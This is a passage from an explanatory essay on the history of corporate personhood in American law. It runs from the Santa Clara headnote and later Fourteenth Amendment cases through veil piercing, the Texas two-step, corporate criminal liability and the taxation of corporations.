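Two weeks after the decision, Davis wrote to Waite to check that his note of the remark was accurate. Waite answered that it recorded "with sufficient accuracy" what he had said. He left it to Davis whether to print the remark, since the justices had "avoided meeting the constitutional question" when they decided the case. Davis printed it and, much less defensibly, put its substance at the top of the headnote as though the Court had decided the point. The historian C. Peter Magrath published the exchange in 1963.

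Scholars still disagree about what Waite meant, and *Frankenstein's Baby* (Atkinson, 2022) collects several of their readings. Some think the justices only meant to protect the shareholders' property. Howard Graham dismissed the printed remark as a fluke, and Winkler blames a dishonest reporter. The letters make it hard to accuse Davis of inventing anything, but it is fair to accuse him of presenting an opening remark as a holding.

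Waite had said that the equal protection clause applied to the railroads, but he had not said whether California's mortgage rule violated it. These were separate questions, because a person entitled to equal protection can still lose the case. Field complained that the second question had gone unanswered.

In the next two cases, the Court accepted that companies were persons but ruled against them. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), a Colorado mining company objected to a licence fee that Pennsylvania charged companies from other states for keeping an office there. Field, writing for the Court, said there was "no doubt" that the word "person" included a private corporation, because a corporation is an association of individuals. But he upheld the fee because a state could set terms for admitting outside companies. In *Minneapolis and St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith*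 (1889), an Iowa farmer sought double damages for three hogs that a train had killed on an unfenced stretch of track. Field again accepted that corporations were persons, but the railway had to pay.

These opinions count against the claim that the doctrine came from a clerk's error. A majority of the Court had now adopted the rule in its own words, and the justice who wrote them had reached the same view in 1882, before the headnote existed. The Court would probably have adopted the doctrine by about 1888 even if Davis had left the remark out.

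The story does, however, point to a real weakness in how the rule was established. In *Beckwith*, Field cited *Santa Clara* as having decided the point, but it had not. The Supreme Court announced its view before hearing argument, then treated the announcement as precedent. Field's circuit court opinion remained the fullest defence of the rule.

### Shareholders as a persecuted minority

Atkinson's archival research helps explain why the justices may have thought the point too obvious to argue. She found that the lawyers for California's railroads and mining companies also represented Chinese immigrants, often before the same federal judges. They brought the two kinds of case together to build a broad reading of equal protection. They extended their argument from freed slaves to Chinese immigrants and then to shareholders, whom they portrayed as another group that hostile legislators had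 singled out.

The corporations and the Chinese litigants shared interests as well as lawyers. The companies wanted Chinese workers, and Chinese merchants in California profited from the workers' immigration. Atkinson therefore calls the Chinese litigants willing partners and rejects the idea that corporate lawyers simply used them. California targeted both groups by making it a crime for a corporation to employ Chinese workers. The state arrested the mining executive Tiburcio Parrott under this law, and the circuit court freed him in 1880.

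Field wrote in the *San Mateo* case that the Fourteenth Amendment protected both "the despised laborer from China" and "the envied master of millions". In his circuit court opinion in *Santa Clara*, he asked how people would react to a law that let white men but not black men deduct their mortgages, or married men but not bachelors. He thought that if California could discriminate against railroads, it could in principle do the same to any of these groups.

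The Supreme Court decided *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* on the same day as *Santa Clara*. San Francisco required a permit to run a laundry in a wooden building, and its officials had refused permits to about 200 Chinese owners while granting them to nearly everyone else. The Court held that this violated equal protection, and the case became a foundation of American civil rights law. Atkinson shows that the same lawyers worked on both cases.

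She suggests that the earlier Chinese and corporate cases had already settled the question that Waite refused to hear. This is plausible but unproven. *Yick Wo* cannot explain his remark, because he made it in January and that case did not reach the justices until April. The earlier rulings came from a lower court and did not bind the Supreme Court, and Waite gave no reasons.

As Atkinson says, the comparison between shareholders and racial minorities was poor because it ignored the enormous difference in their power. A Chinese laundryman could not vote or become a citizen, while the Southern Pacific could hire many of the country's leading lawyers. Opponents of the railroads instead described the corporation as a child of the state that owed its parent obedience. Atkinson's title comes from a speaker at California's constitutional convention in 1878, who compared the corporation to "Frankenstein's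 baby", a creature that grew without limit and tried to eat its maker.

### Counting the cases

According to Winkler, the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases about the rights of African Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations between 1868 and 1912. These well-known figures come from a count that an earlier scholar made in 1912. *The Long March of the Corporate Rights Movement*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the total as 604 cases. Corporations therefore accounted for about 52% of the cases and African Americans for less than 5%.

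The count measures how often companies went to court, so it does not support the reviewer's claim that corporations won most of their cases. Companies lost both *Pembina* and *Beckwith*, which fall within the period. Companies also had more money for appeals and more regulations to challenge, so some gap was likely under any reading of the amendment. The comparison is still damning, mainly because of how the Court treated Black litigants, including in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), where it upheld racial segregation.

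In 1938, the Court struck down a California tax on an insurance company in *Connecticut General Life Insurance Co. v. Johnson*. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting alone, wrote that litigants had invoked the amendment to protect Black Americans in less than half of one per cent of the cases from its first fifty years, and to claim its benefits for corporations in more than half. His figure for corporations matches the earlier count, but his figure for Black Americans is about a tenth of what that count implies, so it is probably a mistake.

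Black's main argument, which did not depend on the figures, was that the word "person" in the amendment did not include corporations at all. He wrote that the public had ratified the amendment after hearing that it would protect weak and helpless human beings, and that nobody had told them it would free companies from state control. This would be a good reply to Conkling even if his story had been true, because voters and state legislators cannot have agreed to a secret purpose.

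Justice William O. Douglas took up the argument in *Wheeling Steel Corp. v. Glander* (1949), another tax case, and Black joined him. Douglas complained that the justices in *Santa Clara* had given no history, logic or reason for their view. He also argued that "person" should have the same meaning throughout the amendment's first section. The section begins by making citizens of "all persons born or naturalized in the United States", and a corporation cannot be born or naturalized. The next sentence bars states from taking a person's life without due process, and a corporation has no life in that sense.

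Field had already met a version of this objection in 1882. He admitted that most of the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government in similar language, seemed to apply only to human beings. But courts had long let companies invoke its protection of property, because taking a company's property hurts its shareholders. This reasoning supports protecting shareholders more than it shows that the company is itself a person. Robert Jackson, who wrote the majority opinion in *Wheeling Steel*, gave a more practical answer. The Court had followed the rule since 1886, more than sixty years earlier, and lawyers on both sides took it for granted. Even Ohio, the state defending its tax, had not challenged it.

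### Hale v. Henkel

The Court began to limit corporate rights early in the twentieth century. Winkler notes that the justices who did so were otherwise notorious for siding with business. They protected corporations' property but not their personal liberty, a distinction that Field had drawn in 1882. In *Northwestern National Life Insurance Co. v. Riggs* (1906), the Court said that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment belonged to natural persons.

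*Hale v. Henkel* (1906) concerned the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. Federal prosecutors were investigating the tobacco trust, a group of companies they suspected of suppressing competition. They ordered Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that made liquorice for tobacco firms, to testify before a grand jury and bring a large part of the company's papers. Hale refused, arguing that the papers might incriminate the company and that the order was an unreasonable search.

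Justice Henry Brown rejected the first argument, holding that a company has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. He reasoned that a human being owes the state no account of his private business, but a corporation is a "creature of the state", so the state can inspect its books to see whether it has abused the powers it received. He added that the government could hardly enforce its laws against corporations if an officer could refuse to hand over papers because they incriminated his company.

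Brown accepted the second argument. A corporation, he wrote, is "but an association of individuals under an assumed name", and its members keep their protection against unreasonable searches when they form one. He found the order too broad because it demanded so many papers that the business might have had to stop. He therefore treated the company as a group of private citizens when protecting its files, although he had treated it as a creature of the state when considering whether it could keep silent.

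Brown could have defended this apparent inconsistency without deciding what a corporation is. A rule against sweeping searches protects the people who work for a company and own it, while a privilege of silence would mostly have protected the company from prosecution. Two justices thought companies should have both rights, and Harlan would have given them neither. Hale still lost because he had also refused to answer the grand jury's questions, and a federal statute had given him immunity from prosecution for anything he said.

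## Limited liability, company groups and corporate crime since 1889

The tobacco trust behind *Hale v. Henkel* was a company group, in which some companies owned shares in others. American law had only recently made this easy. For most of the nineteenth century, a corporation could not buy shares in another unless its charter or a statute specifically allowed it. Businessmen who wanted to combine rival firms in the 1880s used a trust instead. The shareholders of each firm handed their shares to the same few trustees, who ran all the firms together. Courts in New York and Ohio ruled against the sugar and oil trusts in the early 1890s.

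New Jersey's laws of 1888 and 1889 gave corporations the power to buy and hold shares in other corporations, and Standard Oil reorganised under a New Jersey parent company in 1899. Lamoreaux, in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations*, finds that most other states loosened their laws slowly, kept much of their regulation, and tried to hold companies from other states to the same rules. The usual account, in which states raced to copy New Jersey, is therefore greatly exaggerated, according to Lamoreaux. Still, a large group needed only one or two permissive states to incorporate in. When New Jersey tightened its law in 1913, companies began to incorporate in Delaware instead.

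The New Jersey laws were about combining businesses. They didn't need to mention liability, because a company that bought shares had limited liability like any other shareholder. Parent companies therefore got a protection designed for human investors without anyone having to argue separately that they should.

### A parent and its subsidiaries

Suppose Harbor Bread has grown into a large chain and has put each part of its business into a separate company:

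- 10,000 shareholders own all of
  - Harbor Bread, Inc., the parent company, which has $40 million and also owns all of
    - Harbor Ovens, which runs the bakeries and has $10 million
    - Harbor Vans, which delivers the bread and has $200,000

One of the vans hits a cyclist, who wins $3 million in damages. Leaving insurance aside, she can collect $200,000 from Harbor Vans. She can't collect the rest from the parent, which is only a shareholder, or from Harbor Ovens, which is a different legal person. If Harbor Bread had kept everything in one company, it would have had $50.2 million and could have paid her in full. The 10,000 shareholders wouldn't have been personally liable either way, so the extra layer protects the group's money.

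The ordinary arguments for limited liability don't fit the parent very well. A small investor cannot supervise a company's drivers, and might never buy shares if she could lose her home over one crash. Harbor Bread, Inc. chooses the directors of Harbor Vans and can inspect the vans' brakes, and as a company it has no home to lose. Groups also have other reasons to use subsidiaries. A bank that lends to the bakeries can ignore the vans, which is the advantage of asset partitioning, and the group can sell its delivery business as a unit. Some countries also require foreign firms to use a local company. These reasons explain why groups want separate companies, but they don't justify making an injured cyclist bear the cost.

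### When courts pierce the veil

A court can disregard a company's separateness and hold its owner liable, which lawyers call piercing the veil. The tests vary between American states, but a claimant must usually show that the owner ran the company as an extension of himself, and that respecting its separateness would permit a fraud or serious injustice. Judges look for mixed bank accounts, missing records, money the owner has drained from the company, and a company that never had enough money for its line of business. An unpaid debt is not enough by itself, because there is one whenever an owner relies on limited liability.

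*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how hard this can be for an accident victim. A New York taxi ran down John Walkovszky and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to a company with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. William Carlton owned shares in ten such companies, and Walkovszky alleged that they shared finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garages.

New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make Carlton pay. The judges reasoned that if the ten companies were really one business, Walkovszky might have a claim against all of them, but he could reach Carlton's own money only if Carlton was running the taxis in his personal capacity. If the minimum insurance was too low, the court said, the legislature should raise it. Judge Kenneth Keating, dissenting, thought that Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of money to avoid paying people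 like Walkovszky. Walkovszky then rewrote his complaint to allege that Carlton had run the business personally, and the courts allowed it to proceed.

English courts are stricter about piercing the corporate veil. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorce case, Yasmin Prest wanted houses that belonged to companies her husband controlled. Lord Sumption wrote that a court may pierce the veil only when someone already has a legal duty and deliberately uses a company to evade it. The husband had put the houses into companies long before the marriage broke down, so the court could not pierce the veil on that ground. The UK Supreme Court still gave her seven properties because it concluded that the companies held them in trust for him. The court therefore did not have to depart from *Salomon*, and its decision left few cases in which English courts can pierce the veil.

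Thompson published the first large American count of veil-piercing cases in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). Courts had pierced the veil in roughly 40% of about 1,600 cases. Hodge and Sachs extended the count to cases from 1986 to 1995 in *Piercing the Mist* (2008), and McPherson and Raja (2010) covered the next ten years. In *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen combined the later studies with their own data and found lower rates than Thompson's but no significant downward trend. The law firm FBT Gibbons, summarising this literature, puts the rate at between a third and a half, much higher than judges' statements that piercing is rare would suggest.

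These figures cover only cases that courts decided, so they do not mean that a shareholder has a 40% chance of losing his protection. Few creditors bother to sue the owner of a properly run company, and an owner who has obviously looted his company will often settle. Georgakopoulos warns in *Bankruptcy Veil-piercing* that this selection casts doubt on conclusions drawn from success rates.

The same warning applies to the strangest result in the counts. Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 42% of contract cases but only 31% of tort cases, which are claims for wrongs such as careless driving. One would expect the opposite, because a flour merchant can ask the owner for a personal guarantee before delivering, while a pedestrian cannot negotiate with a taxi company. The most likely explanation is that merchants can more often show that somebody lied to them. Gevurtz's *Do Courts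 Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?* examined more than 300 decisions in which courts had pierced the veil. In about three-quarters of them, the judges could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly removed assets. This makes the doctrine look less arbitrary than its critics say, but piercing offers little to someone injured by an honest company with no money.

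Veil piercing is also mostly a risk for small firms. Neither Barber, in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, nor Thompson found a case in which a court had held the shareholders of a publicly traded company personally liable. Thompson also found that courts pierced the veil somewhat less often when the shareholder was another company than when it was a human being. Judges do not seem to have acted on the argument that the case for limited liability is weaker for parent companies.

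### What stronger protection did to pollution

It is hard to measure whether limited liability makes firms more careless, because nearly every company has it. The best evidence comes from a 1998 Supreme Court decision that changed the protection of some parent companies but not others.

*United States v. Bestfoods* concerned a contaminated chemical plant in Michigan. Under the federal law on toxic sites, known as CERCLA or Superfund, the owners and operators of a site must pay to clean it up. The federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for its subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it actively controlled the subsidiary, while others required more. The Supreme Court held that control of the subsidiary was not enough. A parent had to pay only if a court could pierce the veil, or if the parent itself had run the plant operations that dealt with waste and pollution.

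The ruling therefore gave parent companies new protection in the regions where appeals courts had been tougher on them, and changed little elsewhere. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares changes in pollution between these two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose emissions fell by 10% at plants where the law had stayed the same, but by only 3% at plants whose parents had gained protection. Researchers using this method would attribute the seven-point gap to the ruling, assuming that emissions would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage in both groups.

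Akey and Appel found that stronger protection for parents raised their subsidiaries' toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. Emissions rose because the subsidiaries invested less in equipment and processes that reduce pollution, not because they produced more goods. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion of Akey & Appel*, puts the fall in production-related abatement at 15% to 17%. According to Akey and Appel's slides, the increase in emissions came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries. This is what one would expect if liability was the cause, since only a subsidiary that couldn't pay for its own clean-up could leave the bill to others. Investors seem to have noticed too. In their 2018 draft, Akey and Appel reported that shares in the most exposed parents rose by more than 1% when the ruling came.

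This is good evidence that the corporate shield changes how parent companies behave, although the effect is modest. The 2018 draft had estimated it at 10%. The emissions figures come from the factories' own reports, and something else might have changed in the affected regions around the same time. The study measures only a change in parent companies' protection under one law, so it doesn't show what would happen if human shareholders lost their protection, or whether the harm from the pollution outweighed the benefits of the protection.

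### The Texas two-step

A subsidiary normally limits its parent company's liability for future accidents. In the last decade, several large companies have tried to use subsidiaries to limit their liability for harm they had already been accused of causing.

Texas law allows a company to divide into two or more companies and choose which one gets each asset and debt. In the manoeuvre called the Texas two-step, a firm facing thousands of lawsuits divides so that one new company has the business and another has the lawsuits. The company with the lawsuits then files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, the part of American law for reorganising troubled firms. The filing halts the lawsuits, and the business carries on outside bankruptcy.

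Johnson & Johnson tried this three times. Tens of thousands of women said that asbestos in its talc-based baby powder had given them ovarian cancer, which the company denies. In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson divided the subsidiary that sold the powder and put the talc claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Johnson & Johnson stated in a press release that it "did not file for bankruptcy protection" itself. But it had promised LTL about $61.5 billion in funding, and an appeals court ruled in January 2023 that, with that much backing, LTL was not in financial distress. LTL filed again in April with a smaller funding promise, and that case failed for the same reason (Fortune, 2024).

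The company risked a legal challenge with or without the funding promise. If a firm gives its liabilities to an empty shell, its creditors can attack the division as a fraudulent transfer, meaning one that unfairly puts assets out of their reach. But if a rich parent guarantees the shell's funding, it is hard to explain why the shell needs bankruptcy.

Johnson & Johnson made its last attempt in 2024 through a new Texas subsidiary, Red River Talc. According to the judge's opinion in *In re Red River Talc LLC* (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas), the two companies proposed to pay about $9 billion, which Red River said was twice what the claimants would ever get from ordinary lawsuits. Judge Christopher Lopez dismissed the case on 31 March 2025. The plan would have ended claims against companies that were not bankrupt, including claims by women who had not agreed to this.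 The Supreme Court had forbidden such releases in its 2024 *Purdue Pharma* decision, and Cadwalader's *Johnson & Johnson's "Red River" Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025) explains that Lopez refused to make an exception for plans that claimed to pay in full. He also found the voting irregular, and the American Bankruptcy Institute quotes him as saying that the short voting period and other irregularities were "all done to get to 75% at any cost".

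The Texas Lawbook reported that lawyers for three groups of the women asked Lopez to reverse the dismissal so that they could fix the plan or try mediation. Johnson & Johnson did not appeal and went back to fighting the lawsuits. In October 2025 a California jury ordered it to pay $966 million to the family of one user, the largest such verdict in the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026). But in July 2026 a federal judge ordered the ovarian cancer claimants to show why the court should not dismiss their claims, after they withdrew their experts on whether talc had caused particular women's cancers. Five days later Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced a $5.5 billion settlement of about 76,000 claims, on condition that at least 95% of them take part.

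That comes to about $72,000 a claim. The rejected plan offered around $100,000 each, if it covered the 90,000 women in The Texas Lawbook's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the plans covered different claims and paid on different schedules, and the evidence on causation had moved in the company's favour between them. Still, it suggests that keeping a solvent company out of bankruptcy doesn't always leave its victims better off financially. The claimants did keep the right to refuse an offer and go to trial, which some of them valued more than the money.

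Other two-step bankruptcies have lasted much longer. Law360's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11* reports that Bestwall, which took on the asbestos claims of the paper company Georgia-Pacific, had been in bankruptcy for nearly nine years by mid-2026. ABI's *Funding Agreement in a Texas Two-Step Can Be Value* describes the six-year-old case of DBMP, another asbestos spin-off, in which a judge has called for a trial on whether the two-step was a fraudulent transfer. Both companies filed in North Carolina, where the appeals court is more welcoming to solvent debtors. In November 2026, according to Law360's *4th Circ. 'Haven' Sets Up High Court Test On Texas Two-Step*, opponents were again asking the Supreme Court to decide whether Chapter 11 is only for firms in financial distress.

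### Making shareholders pay

In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed abolishing limited liability for torts but keeping it for contracts, since a bank can charge for the risk. Under the plan as they restated it in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, shareholders would owe a proportionate share of any tort damages that exceeded the company's net worth. Their later work on asset partitioning treated limited liability as the less important of its two parts.

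Suppose a company with 10,000 equal shareholders owes $30 million to customers it poisoned but has only $10 million. Under the proportionate rule that Hansmann and Kraakman proposed, the company pays what it has, and each shareholder owes one ten-thousandth of the remaining $20 million, or $2,000. In an ordinary partnership, one rich partner could owe the whole $20 million, so every partner has to worry about how rich the others are. Under the proportionate rule, what each shareholder owes doesn't depend on the others' wealth, and the shares can still trade at a single price. Hansmann and Kraakman expected this price to fall when a company took risks with other people's safety, which would give its managers a reason to be careful. To stop shareholders from escaping liability by selling to someone who couldn't pay just before the company failed, they would have held liable whoever owned the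 shares when managers first realised that large claims were likely.

Janet Cooper Alexander, one of two law professors who replied in 1992, concentrated on enforcement. A court in one state often has no power over a shareholder who lives in another and has done nothing but buy shares, so she thought individual states could not make the rule work, though Congress might. Cost is also a problem, because suing a shareholder is not worthwhile if it costs $3,000 to collect $2,000.

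Joseph Grundfest argued that share markets would defeat the rule even if courts could enforce it. Investors with assets to lose would sell risky shares to people who had none or whom American courts could not reach. They could then buy financial contracts that tracked the share price without making them shareholders. The risky company would still find investors, its share price would hardly fall, and its victims would have nobody to collect from. This seems the more serious objection, because Congress can change the courts' jurisdiction but cannot easily stop people from trading.

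Schley doubts there is much to fix and calls limited liability a "phantom problem". He asks where the uncompensated victims are if it is so dangerous. Walkovszky was one, at least under the insurance first available to him. Others are hard to count, because a victim who learns that a company is empty may never sue. But Schley is right that insurance pays for many accidents that company assets would not cover, and lawmakers have mostly dealt with the problem by requiring more insurance. Verstein suggests charging the state that incorporated the company instead of its shareholders. Delaware earns fees from companies whose victims may live anywhere, and he thinks it would write better rules if it had to bear the cost.

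A narrower reform would make only parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' torts. A parent is easy to find, usually has money, and can't escape liability by selling a few shares. Neither Alexander's objection nor Grundfest's has much force against this reform, and the pollution study suggests that parents would respond to it. The main difficulty is that a group could avoid liability by hiring an independent company to do its dangerous work instead of using a subsidiary. No American state has adopted either version as a general rule, probably because a state that did so alone would lose companies to other states.

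### Corporate crime

A criminal fine on a company makes shareholders pay for wrongs they did not commit, up to the value of their shares. After a manager at the New York Central railroad gave illegal rebates to sugar shippers, the trial court fined the manager $6,000 and the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the larger fine punished innocent shareholders. Innocent IV had likewise objected that excommunicating a whole community would punish its innocent members.

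The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The manager had authority to set rates and had used it for the railroad's benefit, so the Court treated his act and his intent as the railroad's own. It added that corporations now handled most business, and that exempting them from punishment would leave the government with no effective way to stop such abuses. American federal courts still convict companies on this basis, even when the employee was junior and had disobeyed instructions. English law traditionally required someone near the top of the company to be guilty, which made large firms harder to convict than small ones. A 2023 statute also made companies liable for economic crimes committed by their senior managers.

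Prosecutors rarely go as far as the American rule allows. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had some 28,000 employees in the United States, collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the employees' jobs. Prosecutors came to rely on deferred prosecution agreements, in which they file a charge but agree to drop it after a few years if the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and reforms itself.

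Critics complain that companies pay penalties while the people responsible go unpunished. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett found that from 2001 to 2014, prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of the cases in which companies made such agreements or similar ones.

Two of Boeing's 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 prosecutors charged the company with deceiving regulators about the flight-control software, but deferred prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. They charged one employee, a test pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In 2024 prosecutors said that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. In May 2025 the government agreed to drop the charge in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor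 dismissed the case that November, writing that the deal did not secure enough accountability to protect the flying public but that he had no power to refuse it.

Boeing's shareholders paid, including many who had bought their shares after the crashes, and no court convicted anyone. In a large firm, one employee may know about a defect, another may write the misleading document, and a third may sign it, so prosecutors often can't prove that any one of them had the whole crime in mind. The rule that a company can commit a crime doesn't stop prosecutors from convicting individuals too. In the New York Central case, they convicted the manager as well as the railroad. Without corporate liability, prosecutors would have the same trouble with individuals and no case against the firm.

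## The corporation as a taxpayer since 1894

A company is convenient to tax for some of the same reasons it is convenient to prosecute. It has one address and one set of accounts, while its owners may number in the thousands and live anywhere.

If Nora and Piet owned their bakery directly, its profit would be theirs as soon as the bakery earned it, and the state would have two people to tax. They own it through a company, Harbor Bread, so the profit belongs to the company until the board pays a dividend. The state can tax the company when it earns the money, tax the owners when they receive it, or do both. Treating the company as a separate taxpayer doesn't have to increase the total tax, and Congress designed its early income taxes to avoid taxing the same profit twice.

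### Reaching shareholders through their companies

During the Civil War, Congress tried two ways of taxing company profits. Under the act of 1862, railroads and banks paid 3% on their dividends, and shareholders left those dividends out of their own taxable income, according to Bank, in *Entity theory as myth in the origins of the corporate income tax*. This tax was easy to collect but crude, because the rate was the same whatever a shareholder's income. People with incomes above $10,000 owed 5%, so the first Commissioner of Internal Revenue told his assessors to charge rich shareholders the other 2% directly. For most companies, the act of 1864 taxed the shareholders instead, each on a share of the profit, "whether divided or otherwise", meaning whether or not the company had paid it out.

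Congress let the income tax lapse in the 1870s and revived it in 1894, with a 2% tax on personal incomes above $4,000 and on company profits. Historians have usually argued that Congress began to tax the large corporation as a separate person because lawyers had come to see it as one.

Bank thinks this is a myth. States had taxed corporations as separate entities since before the Civil War, and the Supreme Court was upholding such taxes at about the time when Congress chose, in 1864, to tax shareholders directly on company profits. The idea of the corporation as a separate entity was therefore too old to explain the change. He argues instead that wealth had moved into shares and bonds, which people could hide from an assessor much more easily than a farm. Companies paid their dividends openly, so a tax on the company could reach shareholders who did not report their income. He seems right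 about the motive, but the plan still depended on separate personality, because Congress could tax the company only if it had a profit of its own.

The tax lasted less than a year. Charles Pollock, who owned ten shares in a New York bank, sued the bank to stop it from paying. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Pollock v. Farmers’ Loan and Trust Company (1895)* explains that a lawyer looking for a test case had persuaded him to sue. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Suppose two states have the same population and so owe the same amount, $1 million each. If people in one have $50 million of investment income and people in the other have $10 million, the rate is 2% in the richer state and 10% in the poorer one, a difference no legislator could defend. The justices split four to four on whether an income tax was direct, heard the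 case again, and decided by five to four that a tax on income from property was direct. They struck down the whole act, including the tax on companies.

### The excise of 1909

In *Pollock*, Chief Justice Melville Fuller wrote that the Court had not considered taxes on business profits, which earlier judges had sometimes upheld as excises. Excises don't have to be apportioned among the states by population. In 1909 Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment to permit an income tax, and in the meantime it relied on Fuller's distinction to impose "a special excise tax" on companies of 1% of their profit above $5,000. A company that earned $30,000 owed $250. A partnership that earned the same amount owed nothing, and neither did its partners, since there was no personal income tax. Companies could exclude dividends from other companies that had paid the tax, so profit passed up through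 a group was taxed only once.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered fifteen cases together in *Flint v. Stone Tracy Company* (1911). The challengers argued that only states could create corporations, so a federal tax on doing business as a corporation invaded the states' powers. The Court replied that if a state charter exempted a business from federal excise taxes, any partners could avoid such a tax by incorporating.

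The challengers also complained that a company had to pay while a partnership in the same trade did not. The Court answered that the Constitution required only that an excise be the same across the country. In any case, the company had advantages over the partnership. It survived its owners' deaths, its shares were easy to transfer, directors ran it, and its owners were generally not liable for its debts. Congress was taxing the privilege of doing business with these advantages.

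Some of the companies owned municipal bonds, whose interest Congress had no power to tax. The Court said that Congress was not taxing the interest, but only using a company's total income to measure the value of the privilege. This is the weakest part of the opinion, because a tax that rises and falls with profit is hard to tell apart from a tax on profit, and two companies with the same limited liability could owe very different amounts for it. The privilege also came from the states, so Congress was charging for something it had not provided. The challengers also invoked the protection against unreasonable searches that companies had kept in *Hale v. Henkel*, but the Court held that it did not excuse them from filing ordinary tax returns.

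In *Flint*, the Court was concerned with the advantages corporations had, and would have allowed Congress to tax those advantages without settling whether the firm was a person. The decision reads like an application of the concession theory, in which a company pays for what the government gave it, but the tax also covered joint-stock companies, which shared many of the same advantages without quite being corporations.

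After the states ratified the Sixteenth Amendment in 1913, Congress no longer had to tax income under another name. It taxed both companies and individuals but exempted dividends from the basic rate of personal tax until 1936.

### Owners are bound by the company they chose

In 1928 Uly Thompson transferred mortgaged land in Florida to a new company, Moline Properties, because a creditor wanted the company's shares as security for another loan. He repaid the loan in 1933 and regained control. The company had no bank account and kept no books, but it leased part of the land as a parking lot for $1,000, and in 1935 and 1936 it sold its remaining property at a gain. Thompson put the money in his own account and argued that the gain was his because the company was a fiction.

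In *Moline Properties, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the tax authorities that a company was a separate taxpayer from its sole owner, Thompson. A company is taxed separately if it was formed for a business purpose or later carries on business, even if one person owns all of it. Thompson had set up the company at his creditors' request, so he had to accept the tax that came with it. Much the same reasoning had protected Aron Salomon from his company's debts.

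Tax authorities can disregard a company that is a sham or part of a fraud on the tax laws. But a company can easily pass this test if leasing out a parking lot is enough business activity. This has helped taxpayers, including multinational groups that want the authorities to recognize a subsidiary with very little in it.

### What $100 of profit bears today

In 2026 the federal corporate tax rate is 21%, according to Deloitte's *United States Highlights 2026* (2026). MJ's *Federal Tax Rate Card* (2026) lists a top rate of 20% on long-term capital gains, plus a separate 3.8% tax on investment income. Qualified dividends, which include most dividends from American companies, are taxed at the same rates as those gains, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Quick Tax Reference Guide*, so their top combined rate is 23.8%. The top rate on salaries and pass-through profit is 37%, according to the Tax Foundation's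 *2026 Tax Brackets*.

Many owners of pass-through businesses can also deduct 20% of their business income. Congress created this deduction in 2017, when it cut the corporate rate from 35% to 21%. According to Latham & Watkins' *One Big Beautiful Bill Key Business and Investment Impacts*, the premise was that the law should treat corporate and other business income more alike. Congress made the deduction permanent in July 2025. Foster Garvey, a law firm, calculates that it lowers the top rate on this income from 37% to about 29.6%. A bakery's owners can generally qualify, subject to limits based on its payroll and equipment, but a law firm's highly paid partners cannot.

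Suppose Nora and Piet still own all of Harbor Bread, work in the business, and now earn enough to pay the top tax rates. The table tracks $100 of profit, ignoring state taxes. Its last row assumes that the bakery reinvests the money for 20 years at 5% a year before tax, that the owners of a pass-through firm take out only enough to pay their tax on its profit, and that tax rates stay the same.

| | Ordinary corporation | Pass-through, no deduction | Pass-through, with deduction |
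|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the firm pays | $21.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Tax the owners pay | $18.80 | $37.00 | $29.60 |
| What the owners keep if the firm pays out at once | $60.20 | $63.00 | $70.40 |
| What the owners keep if it pays out after 20 years | $131 | $117 | $141 |

If the company pays out its profits at once, the two taxes together come to 39.8%, less than three points above the single tax on a pass-through firm without the deduction. The deduction accounts for most of the gap between the first column and the last. An investor who owns part of a pass-through business but doesn't work in it usually owes the 3.8% tax as well, which brings the total tax without the deduction slightly above the corporation's 39.8%.

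If the owners can wait to take profits out, the corporation does better, because its reinvested profit is taxed at 21% a year, while profit taxed directly to the owners would be taxed at 37%. The corporation overtakes a pass-through firm after about six years if the firm's owners don't get the deduction, and after about 38 years if they do.

These are statutory rates, and many large corporations pay much less than 21%. ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less* (2026) reports that 706 of them together paid 10.4% of their American profits in 2025. At that rate, a shareholder would keep about $68 of the $100 after the top dividend tax, more than Nora and Piet would keep from a pass-through firm without the deduction.

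### The dispute over double taxation

Critics of the corporate tax point out that only people can bear a tax. Harbor Bread has no standard of living, so any tax it pays must leave some person with less. If that person is a shareholder who also pays tax on her dividend, she bears tax twice on the same profit, whereas a partner in a partnership bears it once. The critics add that the tax distorts how firms behave. A company can usually deduct interest but not dividends, so it has a reason to borrow instead of selling shares. The tax also gives owners a reason to keep profit in the company, or not to incorporate.

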